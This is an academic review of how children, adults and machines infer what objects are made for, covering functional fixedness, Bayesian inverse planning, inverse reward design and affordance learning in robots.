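Kelemen and Carey propose that children go through three stages. At first, they think an object is for whatever its user wants at the moment. By about two, they think it has one lasting function of its own. Between four and six, they come to understand that the object has that function because somebody made it for that purpose, and that this purpose also explains its shape and material.

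German and Johnson argued that children reach the last step later, because it requires them to consider what the maker intends the user to intend, which is hard for a young child. Kelemen and Carey reply that the child only needs to think "the maker intends that this thing squeezes lemons", and that three- and four-year-olds can handle more complicated thoughts about other people's minds than that.

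An experiment by DiYanni and Kelemen (2006) shows why the simpler explanation is hard to rule out. Children had to choose between a pestle and a fluffy object for crushing cookies. An adult could persuade three-year-olds, but not two-year-olds, to take the fluffy object by saying it was "made for" crushing. Yet a child who was thinking about a maker should have wondered why anyone would make a crusher out of fluff, as the adults presumably wondered about the dolphins. The three-year-olds may have taken "made for" to mean only that the object was the right tool.

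A better test is to tell children the purpose and have them work out from the objects' structure which one was made for it. Kelemen, Seston and Saint Georges (2012), in *The Designing Mind*, told children that a friend called Ben had made something for crushing popcorn, and that nobody knew which of two objects it was. Both objects could crush popcorn, but one had ridges in its base that caught it. The children tried both. Among four-year-olds, 81% picked the more efficient tool on at least three of four trials, compared with 43% of three-year-olds. In a control group asked only which tool was easier to use, the two ages did equally well on that measure, so the three-year-olds apparently could see the difference but didn't connect it with what Ben would have made.

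In a second study, both tools worked equally well, but one had an extra part that didn't help with the task, such as a suction cup on a tool for ringing a bell. More often than chance, both three- and four-year-olds chose the plain tool as the one Ben had made for ringing the bell, although neither group found it easier to use. This is close to what the newcomer does with the hook, because in both cases a part that the supposed job doesn't explain is evidence against that job.

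Kelemen and colleagues conclude that children have a robust understanding of design by age four. Their experiments show that four-year-olds can reason from an object's structure to its maker's purpose. But nobody in the experiments' stories used the tool for anything else, so the results don't show that four-year-olds would put the maker's purpose ahead of an object's current use, which is what Defeyter and colleagues had tested. A child could easily have the first ability without the second, and part of the dispute about when children understand design may come from treating the two abilities as one.

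In the second study, adults who only had to say which tool was easier to use tended to pick the plain one, although both worked equally well. One explained that the other tool "looks like it was made for something else". The adults' idea of what that tool was for had affected their judgement of what it could do.

### Functional fixedness

Psychologists have known about a stronger form of this effect since Karl Duncker's work in the 1930s. Duncker gave people a candle, a book of matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to fix the candle to a vertical surface so that it could burn. The best solution is to use the tack box as a shelf. People found this harder when the box was full of tacks than when it was empty, because they saw the full box as a container. Duncker called this *functional fixedness*. In *Functional fixedness in tool use*, Munoz Rubke (2018) describes it as learned knowledge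 of a tool's function interfering with the mechanical knowledge people use to find other functions.

If fixedness comes from knowing what a thing is for, children who don't yet tie objects to a design function should not show it. German and Defeyter tested 60 children with a toy bear that could not reach a shelf. The children had building blocks, a box and several useless objects, and the tower they could build was too short unless they turned the box over and built on top of it. Half of the children received the other objects inside the box, and half received them beside it.

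When the box was full, the five-year-olds who found the solution took 45 seconds on average, while six- and seven-year-olds took nearly two minutes. When it was empty, the order reversed, and the seven-year-olds were quickest at 29 seconds. Each group had only ten children, and just four of the seven-year-olds with a full box solved the problem. But German and Defeyter report similar results from another 100 children. About 65% of the five-year-olds used the box whether or not it had been full. Among seven-year-olds, 89% used it if it had been empty and only 18% if it had been full.

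Older children have seen many more boxes, which could explain the difference. To check this, Defeyter and German (2003) taught children the functions of invented tools that none of them had seen before, and found the same pattern. They concluded that older children organise what they know about a tool around its function.

Kelemen and Carey doubt that fixedness measures the design stance. In Kelemen's studies of three- to five-year-olds, the children who went by the maker's purpose were no more prone to fixedness than the others. In a related task, where children listed uses for things like bricks, seven-year-olds gave more conventional answers than five-year-olds, but the difference disappeared when the experimenter made clear that entirely new uses were welcome. Seven-year-olds may just have learned at school to give the expected answer.

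There is also some doubt that design functions are special. German and colleagues gave people an electrical circuit that they could complete by using a wrench as the conductor. People who had just tightened a bolt with the wrench were less likely to solve the problem than people who had not used it. Those who had just tapped in a nail with it were slower to think of the wrench, but solved the problem about as often as people who had not used it. So an improvised use also causes some fixedness, though less than the intended use does.

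The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss thought that people in non-industrial societies would use objects more flexibly because they don't think of each one as having a single narrow job. German and Barrett (2005), in *Functional Fixedness in a Technologically Sparse Culture*, tested this among the Shuar, who live by hunting and gardening in the Amazon region of Ecuador. The Shuar have some manufactured goods but few specialised ones, and no corkscrews or olive pitters. Adolescents averaging 16 years old tried two problems, and those who first saw the object used normally were slower to pick it up and to reach the solution. Fixedness evidently doesn't depend on growing up among specialised gadgets. German and Barrett suggested that design function may be central to how people everywhere think about artifacts, but the wrench experiment makes that harder to infer from fixedness alone.

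In *Artifacts and Original Intent*, Barrett, Laurence and Margolis (2008) tested whether Shuar adults classify an object by what its maker intended or by how someone else later uses it. In one story, a man weaves an object out of string to catch fish, the river carries it away, and another man hangs it between two trees and rests in it. Siding with the maker in this story meant calling the object a fishing net. The 24 Shuar sided with the maker 74% of the time, and 108 British students did so 62% of the time. Neither group's answers changed significantly when they were told that the second man's whole community rested in such objects.

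Barrett and colleagues are cautious about their result. Nearly half of the students sided with the maker in half of the stories or fewer, which is too many students to dismiss as noise. Students also chose the maker's category more often when the question named it first (69% of the time) than when it came second (51%). Many people may lean only slightly toward the maker, and the phrase "if you had to choose" may make that leaning look like a firm belief.

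### The mop, the pencil and the whistle

Chaigneau, Barsalou and Sloman (2004) proposed the *HIPE theory*, which explains an object's function through four factors in one causal chain. They thought psychologists were wrong to explain function only by what an object can do or only by what somebody intended. In their theory, an object's *design history* (why somebody made it, if anyone did) affects its *physical structure*, and a user's *goal* affects the user's *action*. Structure and action together produce the result.

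The theory implies that if people know the structure and the action in full, the history and the goal should make no further difference, just as someone who can see that a kettle is boiling doesn't need to ask whether anyone switched it on. It also implies that people will use the history and the goal to guess when they don't know the structure or the action.

To test the first consequence, the experimenters wrote stories about three household objects. In the main mop story, Jane wants to wipe up some water, so she makes an object out of thick cloth and a four-foot stick. Later John, who also has a spill to wipe up, finds the object and presses the cloth against the water. Each of the other versions spoils one factor:

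- **History:** Jane is pushing rubbish into an overflowing box with a stick, and a bundle of cloth gets stuck to it without her noticing.
- **Structure:** Jane uses plastic bags instead of cloth.
- **Goal:** John is looking for something to eat and picks up the object absent-mindedly.
- **Action:** John holds the object upside down and presses the bare wood against the water.

The pencil was a lightly burned stick, which in the spoiled history had merely fallen out of an ash bucket. The whistle was a seashell with a broken tip. People rated from 1 to 7 how likely John was to have wiped up the water, how well the story illustrated a mop's function, and how appropriate it was to call the object a mop.

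Musker and Pavlick (2023), who later gave the same stories to language models in *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4*, report that people's ratings of result and function fell far more when the mop was made of plastic bags or used upside down than when it was made by accident or John was absent-minded. Ratings of the name depended much more on structure than on anything else. Musker and Pavlick find this reasonable, since flattening a bowl does more to stop it being a bowl than using it as a spoon does.

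In a second experiment, people gave lower ratings when the history or the goal was wrong, even though the structure and action were unchanged, and even lower ratings when both were wrong. This contradicts the strict form of the theory, which predicts no effect.

### Is the maker's purpose only evidence?

These results seem to favour Dennett. If a stick with cloth on the end is nearly as good an example of a mop when it came together by accident as when someone made it on purpose, people might care about the maker's purpose only because it usually indicates what the object can do. The design stance would then be a way of guessing at an object's structure, and people would have little use for it once they could see the structure clearly.

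But the mop stories and the lemon-squeezer stories test different things. In the mop stories, the spoiled history removes the maker's purpose without replacing it with another, and the remaining facts all point to mopping. In Kelemen's stories, the object does both jobs well, so people can't tell from its structure which one it is for. Whether a story "illustrates the function of a mop" is also mainly a question about what John did, and people can answer it without deciding what Jane's object is for. A small flaw in the wording may also have led some readers to credit Jane with a purpose, because the accidental version, as Musker and Pavlick print it, still has John finding "the object that Jane had made".

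Chaigneau, Castillo and Martinez (2007), in *Why do People Prefer Historically Intended Functions?*, later tested whether the maker's purpose matters beyond what it reveals about structure. They made up objects from an ancient culture, such as a sharpened stake inside a metal tube. The inventor might use it for tattooing while an assistant used it to take the soft centre out of a bitter fruit, or the other way round. Both uses worked about equally well. Of 48 students, over 60% gave higher ratings to the inventor's use and about 30% to the assistant's. The objects were new to everyone, so the preference can't have come from memories of how people normally use them.

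A second experiment, with 128 students, used objects that did one of two jobs clearly better than the other. The students who judged function preferred the inventor's purpose overall. The preference was statistically significant when the object served that purpose badly but, oddly, smaller and not significant when the object served it well. If the maker's purpose mattered only as evidence about what an object does well, the students should have abandoned it when they could see that the object did something else better. The ratings in the first experiment stayed near the middle of the scale, so few people can have thought that the other use was simply wrong.

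Chaigneau and colleagues leave two explanations open. People may simply think that an object is for whatever its designer intended. Or they may hold the designer responsible for the object's existence, roughly as they would hold someone responsible for an action, and feel that the intended function should be honoured.

The most plausible reading is that people use the maker's purpose in two ways. They use it as evidence about an object's structure when judging whether the object will do a job, and can largely ignore it once they have seen the structure for themselves. Many also give it some weight in its own right when deciding what the object is *for*.

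In the workshop, someone who can see that the hook fits the filter's handle can pull out the filter without caring who bent the wire. But after reading every word of the note, the newcomer still does not know what will happen to the filter on two shifts a day. The author's purpose is therefore still useful evidence at that point, whereas Jane's purpose is not once John has seen the cloth and the stick.

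## How can a maker's purpose be calculated from what was made?

A newcomer who guesses that the wire hook is for pulling out the filter is combining two judgments. One is how plausible that purpose was before the newcomer looked at the hook's shape. The other is how likely someone with that purpose would have been to bend the wire this way. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, combines them:

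P(purpose | product, conditions) ∝ P(purpose) × P(product | purpose, conditions)

The vertical bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(purpose) is the *prior*, the probability of the purpose before anyone considers what was made. The last term is the *likelihood*, the probability that a maker with that purpose, working in those conditions, would have made this thing. The newcomer multiplies prior by likelihood for every purpose on the list, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to one.

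Suppose the newcomer first thinks the hook is equally likely to be for coats or for the filter. Someone making a filter-puller might bend the wire to fit the filter's handle half the time, while someone making a coat hook might produce the same bend by accident one time in fifty. Multiplying each purpose's starting probability by its chance of producing the bend gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the filter and 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 for coats. The probability that the hook is for the filter is therefore 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01), or about 96%.

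The conditions matter too. If the workshop's only wire came already bent into that shape, both makers would have hung up the same hook, and the bend would be no evidence for either purpose.

Psychologists call this kind of reasoning *inverse planning*. People know from making their own plans what a sensible person with a given goal would do, so they can work backwards from what somebody did or made to that person's goal.

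### Copied or invented?

Several experiments have tested whether people reason about objects this way. In most, participants judged whether one maker had copied another, because a Bayesian reasoner and someone who only compares appearances should reach different answers.

In *Intuitive archeology*, Schachner, Brady and colleagues (2018) showed 48 students pairs of toy train tracks, built by two people to connect two houses on a grid, and asked whether one builder had copied the other. Someone judging only by appearance would say that identical tracks were copied. A Bayesian reasoner would also consider how likely the second builder was to come up with that track alone. Most people like an efficient route, so two builders may well arrive at the same short track without copying. If both tracks take the same long detour, that is stronger evidence of copying.

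The students' answers followed the Bayesian pattern:

| Two identical tracks | Judged copied |
|---|---|
| Shortest tracks | 32.2% |
| Longest tracks | 83.7% |
| A long detour with nothing in the way | 83.3% |
| The same detour, but around a barrier | 56.3% |
| Short tracks, builders "just having fun" | 45.8% |
| Short tracks, builders trying to be quick | 8.3% |
| Short tracks, builders seated far apart | 16.6% |

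The barrier result is the most informative because the tracks looked exactly the same in both cases. Only the conditions had changed, and the barrier made the detour the best route available.

Schachner and colleagues also expressed the reasoning as a mathematical model. It combined a 10% prior chance of copying with a preference for short tracks among people building independently. The experimenters chose these values beforehand because they seemed plausible. The model accounted for 93% of the variation in the students' judgments across different pairs of tracks. A model that used only similarity accounted for 69% and did worse under every reasonable setting.

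People might still have only a special rule about efficiency, not a general ability to reason about makers. *Detecting social transmission in the design of artifacts via inverse planning* (Hurwitz, Brady and Schachner, 2019) therefore used a task in which efficiency played no part. Two people each joined a coloured handle to a shaped rod to make a tool for pressing a button inside a box. They chose from either two or ten of each part. One box had a round hole that every rod fitted, and the other had a star-shaped hole that only one rod fitted.

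For the rods alone, the calculation is short. If the second person copied, the rods match unless that person slips. If not, they match by chance once in every R times, where R is the number of rods that work:

P(copied | rods match) = P(copied) × (1 − error) / [P(copied) × (1 − error) + P(not copied) × 1/R]

A 9% prior chance of copying and a 10% error rate fitted the data best. With these values, a match raises the probability of copying from 9% to 47% when ten rods work, but only to 15% when two work. When only one rod works, the probability stays close to the prior, at about 8%, because anyone who solved the puzzle had to use that rod.

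The judgments of the 108 adults in the experiment shifted in the directions the model predicted. When every rod worked and the tools were identical, 33% inferred copying if the builders had two rods and two handles to choose from, and 83% if they had ten of each. When the rods matched, 52.8% inferred copying with the round hole but only 21.5% with the star-shaped one. The shape of the hole made no difference to judgments about matching handles, which is correct because all the handles worked with both boxes. The full model accounted for 75% of the variation and did better than three simpler versions that ignored the number of parts, the shape of the hole or both. It did not predict that people would give matching rods more weight than matching handles even when all the rods worked, as if the part that does the job were better evidence about its maker.

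Children show some of the same pattern. In *Children use inverse planning to detect social transmission in design of artifacts* (Pesowski, Quy and colleagues, 2020), 52 children aged seven to nine saw the train tracks and judged 67% of the inefficient ones copied, but only 33% of the efficient ones. Another 160 children, aged four and five, built a tool for one of the two boxes and then watched a Cookie Monster puppet build the same tool. With the round hole, 68.75% said the puppet had copied them, compared with 40% with the star-shaped hole. These differences rule out judging by similarity alone. But the experimenters did not fit a Bayesian model to the children's answers, so the results don't show that the children weighed the evidence as Bayes' rule requires.

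In all three studies, participants already knew what the tracks and tools were for. They had to work out where a design came from, whereas the newcomer with the hook has to work out its purpose. Both tasks depend on judging what a person with a certain goal would have made in certain conditions, which people evidently do quite well. *Traces of Our Past* (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024) reviews other studies in which people did infer goals. Adults could reconstruct what somebody had been doing from a small pile of cookie crumbs, and a Bayesian model predicted their answers accurately. Children looked at a picture of a dresser with some drawers open and inferred whether someone had been searching it or just playing. But people leave crumbs and open drawers behind without meaning to make anything, so the evidence that people use inverse planning to find an artifact's design function is mostly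 indirect.

### A reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an AI agent should treat its reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted. Agents usually treat the reward function as the definition of success.

In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a pot of gold quickly, keeping to dirt paths rather than grass where possible. She writes a reward function that produces this behaviour on the maps she has in mind, none of which contains lava. Because the function has no penalty for lava, a robot that takes the function literally will drive into any lava in its way in the real world.

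The method rests on the assumption that designers choose reward functions that would lead to good behaviour in the *training environment*, the setting they had in mind or tested in. Let r be the reward function that Alice wrote, R the true one that captures what she wants, and M the training environment. Then

P(r | R, M) ∝ exp(β · V)

where V is the amount of *true* reward that the robot would collect, on average, by pursuing r in M. The number β expresses how competent the designer is. At zero, she picks reward functions at random. If one function would earn one unit of true reward more than another, she is about 2.7 times as likely to write it when β is 1, and about 20 times as likely when β is 3.

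Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(R | r, M) ∝ P(R) × exp(β · V) / Z(R)

Z(R) is the sum of exp(β · V) over all the reward functions that Alice could have written. Without it, a candidate R that gave high rewards for everything would seem to explain any r well. Computing Z(R) exactly is usually impossible, because it requires working out how the robot would behave under every one of those functions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it either by sampling some of the functions or by treating the behaviour that r produces in training as if Alice had demonstrated it, with β as the number of demonstrations. The second method lets the robot apply *inverse reinforcement learning*, an older technique that infers a reward function from somebody's behaviour.

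Two candidates for what Alice wants might differ only in whether they treat lava as harmless or as a disaster. M has no lava, so the robot would collect the same true reward there under either candidate. V and Z are therefore the same for both, and Alice's function is equally likely under each. Reading the reward function should leave the robot exactly as unsure about lava as it was before.

If the training maps had contained lava, a reward function with no penalty for lava might well have sent the robot through it. A competent designer who wanted the robot to avoid lava would have noticed, so the missing penalty would be evidence that she didn't mind the robot crossing it. An omission is evidence of what a designer wanted only if it would have made a difference in the conditions she had in mind.

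### Acting on the uncertainty

The robot may still enter lava when it is unsure about it. If it maximised its expected reward, it would in effect act on the average of all the candidate reward functions, and that average might make lava look harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot plan for the worst case. It samples candidates from the distribution it has inferred, finds each path's lowest score under any of them, and takes the path whose lowest score is highest. A path through lava scores very badly under some candidates, while a path over dirt scores reasonably well under all of them, so the robot takes the dirt path.

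Adding a constant to every score can change which path looks safest without changing what the designer prefers, so "worst" has to be defined relative to some point of comparison. In preliminary tests, the robot's typical behaviour in training worked best as that point. With this comparison, the robot tends to do what it would have done in training when it is unsure.

They tested the method on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, including lava, and reliably avoided the lava that a literal robot crossed. Another version tested *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high score in a way its designer did not want. Two sensors gave matching readings during training, but in the test one of them misidentified lava as the target. The reward function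 relied on that sensor, so the literal robot headed for the lava. The cautious robot could not tell which sensor was right, so it went to a target that both identified.

A harder version had no lava indicator. Instead, the robot received 50 numbers describing each square, and the designer worked out the rewards from examples of dirt, grass and target only. The method still helped when the reward was a weighted sum of those raw numbers. When the designer had first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

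The main drawback of worst-case planning is that it avoids anything unfamiliar. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid even a giant pot of gold if nothing like it had appeared in training. They suggest that the robot should use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer.

### More evidence from the designer

One way to learn more about a designer's purpose is to collect several reward functions. Designers normally adjust a single function until it works in every test environment, but a change that fixes behavior in one environment often breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate function for each environment. The program then multiplied the likelihoods, treating each function as separate evidence about the same true reward.

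Thirty people tried this on grid maps and sixty on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. On average, people took 51.4% less time than with a single function, and the results had 69.8% less *regret*, which is the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained some but not all of the features that mattered. However, the participants could see the path they were supposed to produce, so they never had to decide what they wanted.

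Another approach is to ask the designer questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which Alice has a program that shops for flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward function until the program picks the $7 non-stop daytime flight, the best on offer, without noticing that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. Knowing the best flight doesn't reveal which of the others she would prefer. The program then offers her two reward functions, one that would choose a $6 overnight flight and one that would choose an $8 daytime flight. When she picks the second, the program learns that she dislikes flying overnight.

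In simulations, a series of small questions like this soon did better than ordinary inverse reward design, in one test after five questions. No real people answered the questions. The method also cannot help with lava, because choosing between reward functions reveals nothing about a feature that is absent from the training environment.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) addresses that gap by having the program propose new environments. The program chooses the environment in which the designer's next reward function would give the most information about the true reward. In a test with a simulated car merging into another lane, and 14 robotics experts as designers, the resulting reward functions led to fewer collisions and other violations than when the program proposed random or crowded roads. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, such as a nearly empty road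 with two other vehicles, where the existing reward function made the car crash. But the program can propose only environments that its simulator can produce, so somebody still has to think of lava, or at least build a simulator that could generate it.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) presents a more recent way to question the designer. The method guides non-experts from a task description to a list of measurable outcomes, then finds the weights by asking which of two courses of events they prefer. It builds a reward function from the person's aims, whereas inverse reward design starts with a function that somebody has already written.

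### From reward functions to instructions

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, applied the same mathematics to language. Their speaker knows which mushrooms are good and chooses words that will help a listener pick well. The speaker can give an instruction ("take that one") or a description ("blue ones are bad"). How useful the words are depends on how far ahead the speaker is thinking:

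usefulness = reward from the mushrooms in view + (H − 1) × average reward from other mushrooms

H is the number of choices the speaker has in mind. When H is 1, only the present choice counts, and speakers often give instructions. In the simulations, speakers used only descriptions when H was above 2, since descriptions still apply when the mushrooms change. The workshop's note is an instruction in this sense. A description, such as "The filter clogs after about forty hours of running", would have covered the second shift.

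A listener who knows H can infer what the speaker values from their words, and does better on future mushrooms than a literal listener. But a listener who assumes the speaker was thinking further ahead than they were generalizes too broadly and does worse than a literal one. Inferring a speaker's purpose can therefore hurt a listener's performance even when the speaker is competent and cooperative. Sumers and colleagues tested a remedy in which the listener treats H as unknown and infers it together with the speaker's values. This made the listener more cautious but avoided the harm.

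*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes a later system that handles incomplete instructions from a person who is also doing part of the job. For each possible goal, a language model estimates how likely a person with that goal would be to say those words, and a planner estimates how likely they would be to take the observed actions. Combining the two estimates identified people's goals much more accurately than following the words literally or watching the actions alone. The tests took place in small simulated worlds with a known list of possible goals.

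### The workshop note in numbers

The newcomer can now do the calculation for "Clean the filter every Monday". Suppose the note has two possible purposes, keeping the airflow up and passing a weekly inspection, and the newcomer gives them priors of 0.6 and 0.4 based on experience with similar machines. An author with either purpose might write this note, rather than another, about half the time.

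The note alone gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for airflow and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for the inspection. Dividing each by the total of 0.50 leaves the newcomer's probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4. Both purposes called for the same cleaning while the machine ran one shift a day, so reading the note more closely won't help. Rereading Alice's reward function doesn't help the robot with lava for the same reason.

Then the newcomer notices a log of airflow readings hanging beside the note. The probability that someone would keep such a log is 0.8 if they cared about airflow and 0.2 if they cared only about the inspection.

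| Purpose | Prior | Chance of the note | Chance of the log | Multiplied | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the airflow up | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| Pass a weekly inspection | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The probability that the note is about airflow rises to about 0.86, which favours a second cleaning each week now that the machine runs two shifts. (How far AI agents look for evidence of this kind in their surroundings is a separate matter.)

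The second cleaning helps only if the purpose is airflow, so it is worth doing if 0.86 times the harm it would prevent is more than the trouble of cleaning. The harm therefore has to be more than about 1.2 times the trouble, compared with about 1.7 times before the newcomer saw the log. If a clogged filter can damage the machine, the second cleaning was already a good idea before the newcomer saw the log, and the log strengthens the case for it.

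The newcomer needs more confidence to skip a cleaning while the machine is idle than to add one, because skipping might make the workshop fail an inspection. The odds are six to one in favour of airflow, or about 86%, so the newcomer should skip only if a failed inspection would be less than six times as bad as an unnecessary cleaning. It is probably much worse than that, so 86% is not enough. Worst-case planning gives the same answer, because cleaning on Mondays and Thursdays satisfies both purposes, as does cleaning on Mondays while the machine is idle.

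If the author is available, a good question is "Would you want it cleaned if the machine hadn't run all week?" The answer should be no under one purpose and yes under the other. Like the choice between the two flights, the question is about a case that hadn't come up when the author was writing.

### A competent author

These calculations assume that the author was reasonably good at choosing means to an end, and inverse reward design represents how good with β. Mindermann and colleagues note that setting β too low wastes information, while setting it too high can lead the program to infer too much from the designer's choices. The newcomer faces the same problem with the log. If the workshop hangs a log beside every machine out of habit, or if inspectors require one, the log is equally likely under both purposes and the probability of airflow goes back to 0.6.

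Real designers also make systematic mistakes, such as always forgetting the same kind of thing. The model in inverse reward design assumes that Alice errs at random, with worse errors being rarer. It therefore doesn't account for them, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge.

A wrong idea of the author does the most damage when two pieces of evidence conflict. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) imagine that Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A method based on what people say infers with high confidence that she prefers toast, while one based on what they do infers with high confidence that she prefers cake. At least one of these methods must rest on a wrong idea of Alice. Multiplying the likelihoods, as Bayes' rule recommends, then gives every candidate preference a tiny value, and dividing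 these values by their total may produce a nonsensical answer.

They recommend becoming less certain instead. Their method simulates an agent that sometimes pursues one reward and sometimes the other, then infers reward functions that would explain the mixture. In a toy kitchen, the resulting agent would ideally make dough, which it needs for both toast and cake, and stop there until it knew more. They proved that following any of the inferred reward functions does at least as well as following the worse of the two originals. But this version fails if both originals are wrong and Alice wants pasta, because the flour she needs has gone into the dough. A variant that allows for more kinds of error keeps the flour, but is less likely to act when the two sources agree.

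### Known original conditions

The reader also has to know the author's circumstances to do the calculation. The robot has to know that Alice's maps contained no lava, and the newcomer has to know that the author was writing for one shift a day, which can't be learned from an undated note. Suppose the newcomer thinks there is a 30% chance that the author wrote the note after the second shift began, in which case cleaning once a week is still enough. The probability that the filter needs a second cleaning then falls from 0.86 to 0.86 × 0.7, or about 0.6. Most doubts about the author's competence would change the probability less, and finding out the date would settle whether the second shift had begun.

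*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines a related mistake, in which a robot is wrong about the options a person had. If Alice had no better path available, her choice of a poor one is little evidence of what she likes. In the paper's analysis, the effects depended on the kind of mistake, and some kinds neither helped nor harmed on average. Similarly, if whoever wrote the workshop note had only a small card to write on, the note's brevity is no evidence that they thought nothing else mattered.

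Some designers may not have had particular conditions in mind. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that a designer's reward function depends on what the designer wants but not otherwise on the environment the agent works in. If that is right, the environment doesn't affect the likelihood, so a reader can't use the environment to explain what the designer left out.

### A list that contains the truth

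Bayes' rule divides probability only among the purposes on the list. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, the foreman keeps replacing the note only to give apprentices practice. The newcomer, who has considered only airflow and the inspection, discovers that the note is new and that the filter cleans itself. If this discovery had a one-in-a-hundred chance under either purpose, both results shrink by a factor of a hundred. Dividing by their total cancels the change, so the newcomer remains 86% sure of the wrong purpose.

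Robots have the same difficulty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes something close to the true reward. For instance, if the robot described terrain only by its amounts of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would capture what Alice wants. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) explains that keeping track of uncertainty doesn't solve this, because the robot still assumes that one of its hypotheses is correct.

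The remedy proposed there is for the robot to check how well its best hypothesis explains what the person did, and to learn less when the fit is poor. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) tested this with people who physically corrected a robot's movements. The robot drew far fewer wrong lessons from corrections that concerned something outside its hypotheses, and it still learned properly from relevant ones, but it could not tell what the missing hypothesis was.

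The newcomer can make the same check by looking at the one-in-a-hundred figure before dividing it out. If the note is that unlikely under every purpose on the list, the newcomer has reason to look for another purpose or to ask the foreman why the note is there.

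## Do machines that learn what objects can do also learn what they are for?

In the calculations for the workshop's hook, the reader already knew what a bent wire can do. A machine has to learn this first. Early robots learned affordances by handling objects, later programs learned them from pictures that people had labelled, and the newest models learn them from very large collections of text and images. These kinds of training differ in how much they reveal about why people made the objects.

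### Learning by trial

Montesano, Lopes and colleagues (2007), in *Modeling Affordances using Bayesian networks*, had a humanoid robot learn affordances by acting on the objects around it. It stored what it learned in a *Bayesian network*, a set of variables with arrows showing which ones influence which, and probabilities attached to the arrows. The method works roughly as follows:

1. Programmers give the robot a few ready-made actions. In the early trials that *Gaussian Mixture Models for Affordance Learning using Bayesian Networks* (2024) describes, these were tapping, touching and grasping.
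2. The robot tries the actions on objects of different shapes, colours and sizes. It records the effects, such as how fast the object moved and whether the hand stayed in contact with it.
3. A program sorts the measurements into a few categories, such as small and large, or slow and fast.
4. The robot estimates which variables depend on which, and how strongly. Colour should turn out to have no influence on whether a thing rolls.

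The finished network gives the probability of each effect for a given action and object. Suppose a ball rolled in 18 of 20 trials when the robot tapped it, but in only one of 20 when the robot grasped it. If someone then asks the robot to make a ball roll, it will choose to tap, as in the example in *Beyond the Self* (2019). The network can also infer an action from its effect. If another agent makes a ball roll, and a tap and a grasp were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the agent tapped it is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%. The newcomer used the same rule to infer the hook's purpose, but here the rule gives only the agent's action, not the reason for it.

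*Learning at the Ends* (2018) extended this kind of network from the robot's hand to tools. The network uses the features of the tool, the target object and the action to predict how far the target will move. *Planning with affordances* (2025) still uses learning by trial. Its agent attempts every available action on each object in an otherwise empty environment, and assumes that an action is impossible for an object if it never succeeds.

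A robot that practised on the workshop's hook could learn that the hook drags light things and hangs from a nail. But it would have no grounds to conclude that the hook is for pulling out the filter, because none of its variables represents a maker or what a maker wanted.

### Learning from labels and from text

By the 2020s many researchers were training programs to recognise affordances in images, as *Multi-step planning with learned effects of partial action executions* (2023) describes. Some of these programs assign an affordance to a whole object, and others assign one to each pixel. To train the second kind, a person might label the pixels of a knife's blade "cut" and those of its handle "grasp", and the program learns to label knives it has never seen in the same way.

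Such labels bring in some knowledge of what things are usually for. *Affordances in Robotic Tasks* (2020) describes a project by Thomaz and Cakmak, who labelled sample objects with their most obvious affordance before a robot explored them. The most obvious thing to do with a cup is normally what its maker intended. So a program trained this way will often name the design function, but its training doesn't distinguish that function from any other use that people find obvious.

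A *vision-language model* is a language model with an added component that converts images into a form the model can process alongside text. Developers use these models to plan a robot's actions or, after more training, to control its movements directly. Because the models learn from what people have written about objects, their training data can include explicit statements of why someone made an object. But people write just as freely about how they use objects and how they could use them, so a model may not distinguish an object's intended purpose from its actual and possible uses.

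### Telic and agentive roles

The linguist James Pustejovsky developed a theory of word meaning that makes part of this distinction explicit. In his theory, the dictionary entry for a noun can include a *telic role*, which is what the thing is for, and an *agentive role*, which is how it came to exist. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy (2016), in *VoxML*, used the theory to describe objects for three-dimensional simulations. In simplified form, their entry for a chair x contains:

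telic: z sits in x

agentive: w made x

They add that an artifact serves its purpose only in suitable circumstances, and write this as C → [π]R, meaning that if conditions C hold, doing π brings about result R. A chair can be sat on only if it is upright, its seat is clear, and it can bear the person's weight.

VoxML also separates two kinds of affordance. *Gibsonian* affordances are basic manipulations such as grasping, moving, holding and turning. *Telic* affordances are the goal-directed activities that people do through these manipulations, such as drinking from a cup by grasping and lifting it.

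With these roles it is easy to see how little the label "can cut" tells anyone:

| Object | Can it cut? | Telic role | Agentive role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen knife | Yes | Cutting food | Somebody made it |
| Ruler | Soft things, such as a cucumber | Measuring | Somebody made it |
| Splinter of a dropped glass | Yes | None | It broke off by accident |

The label is true of all three objects, but cutting is the design function of only one.

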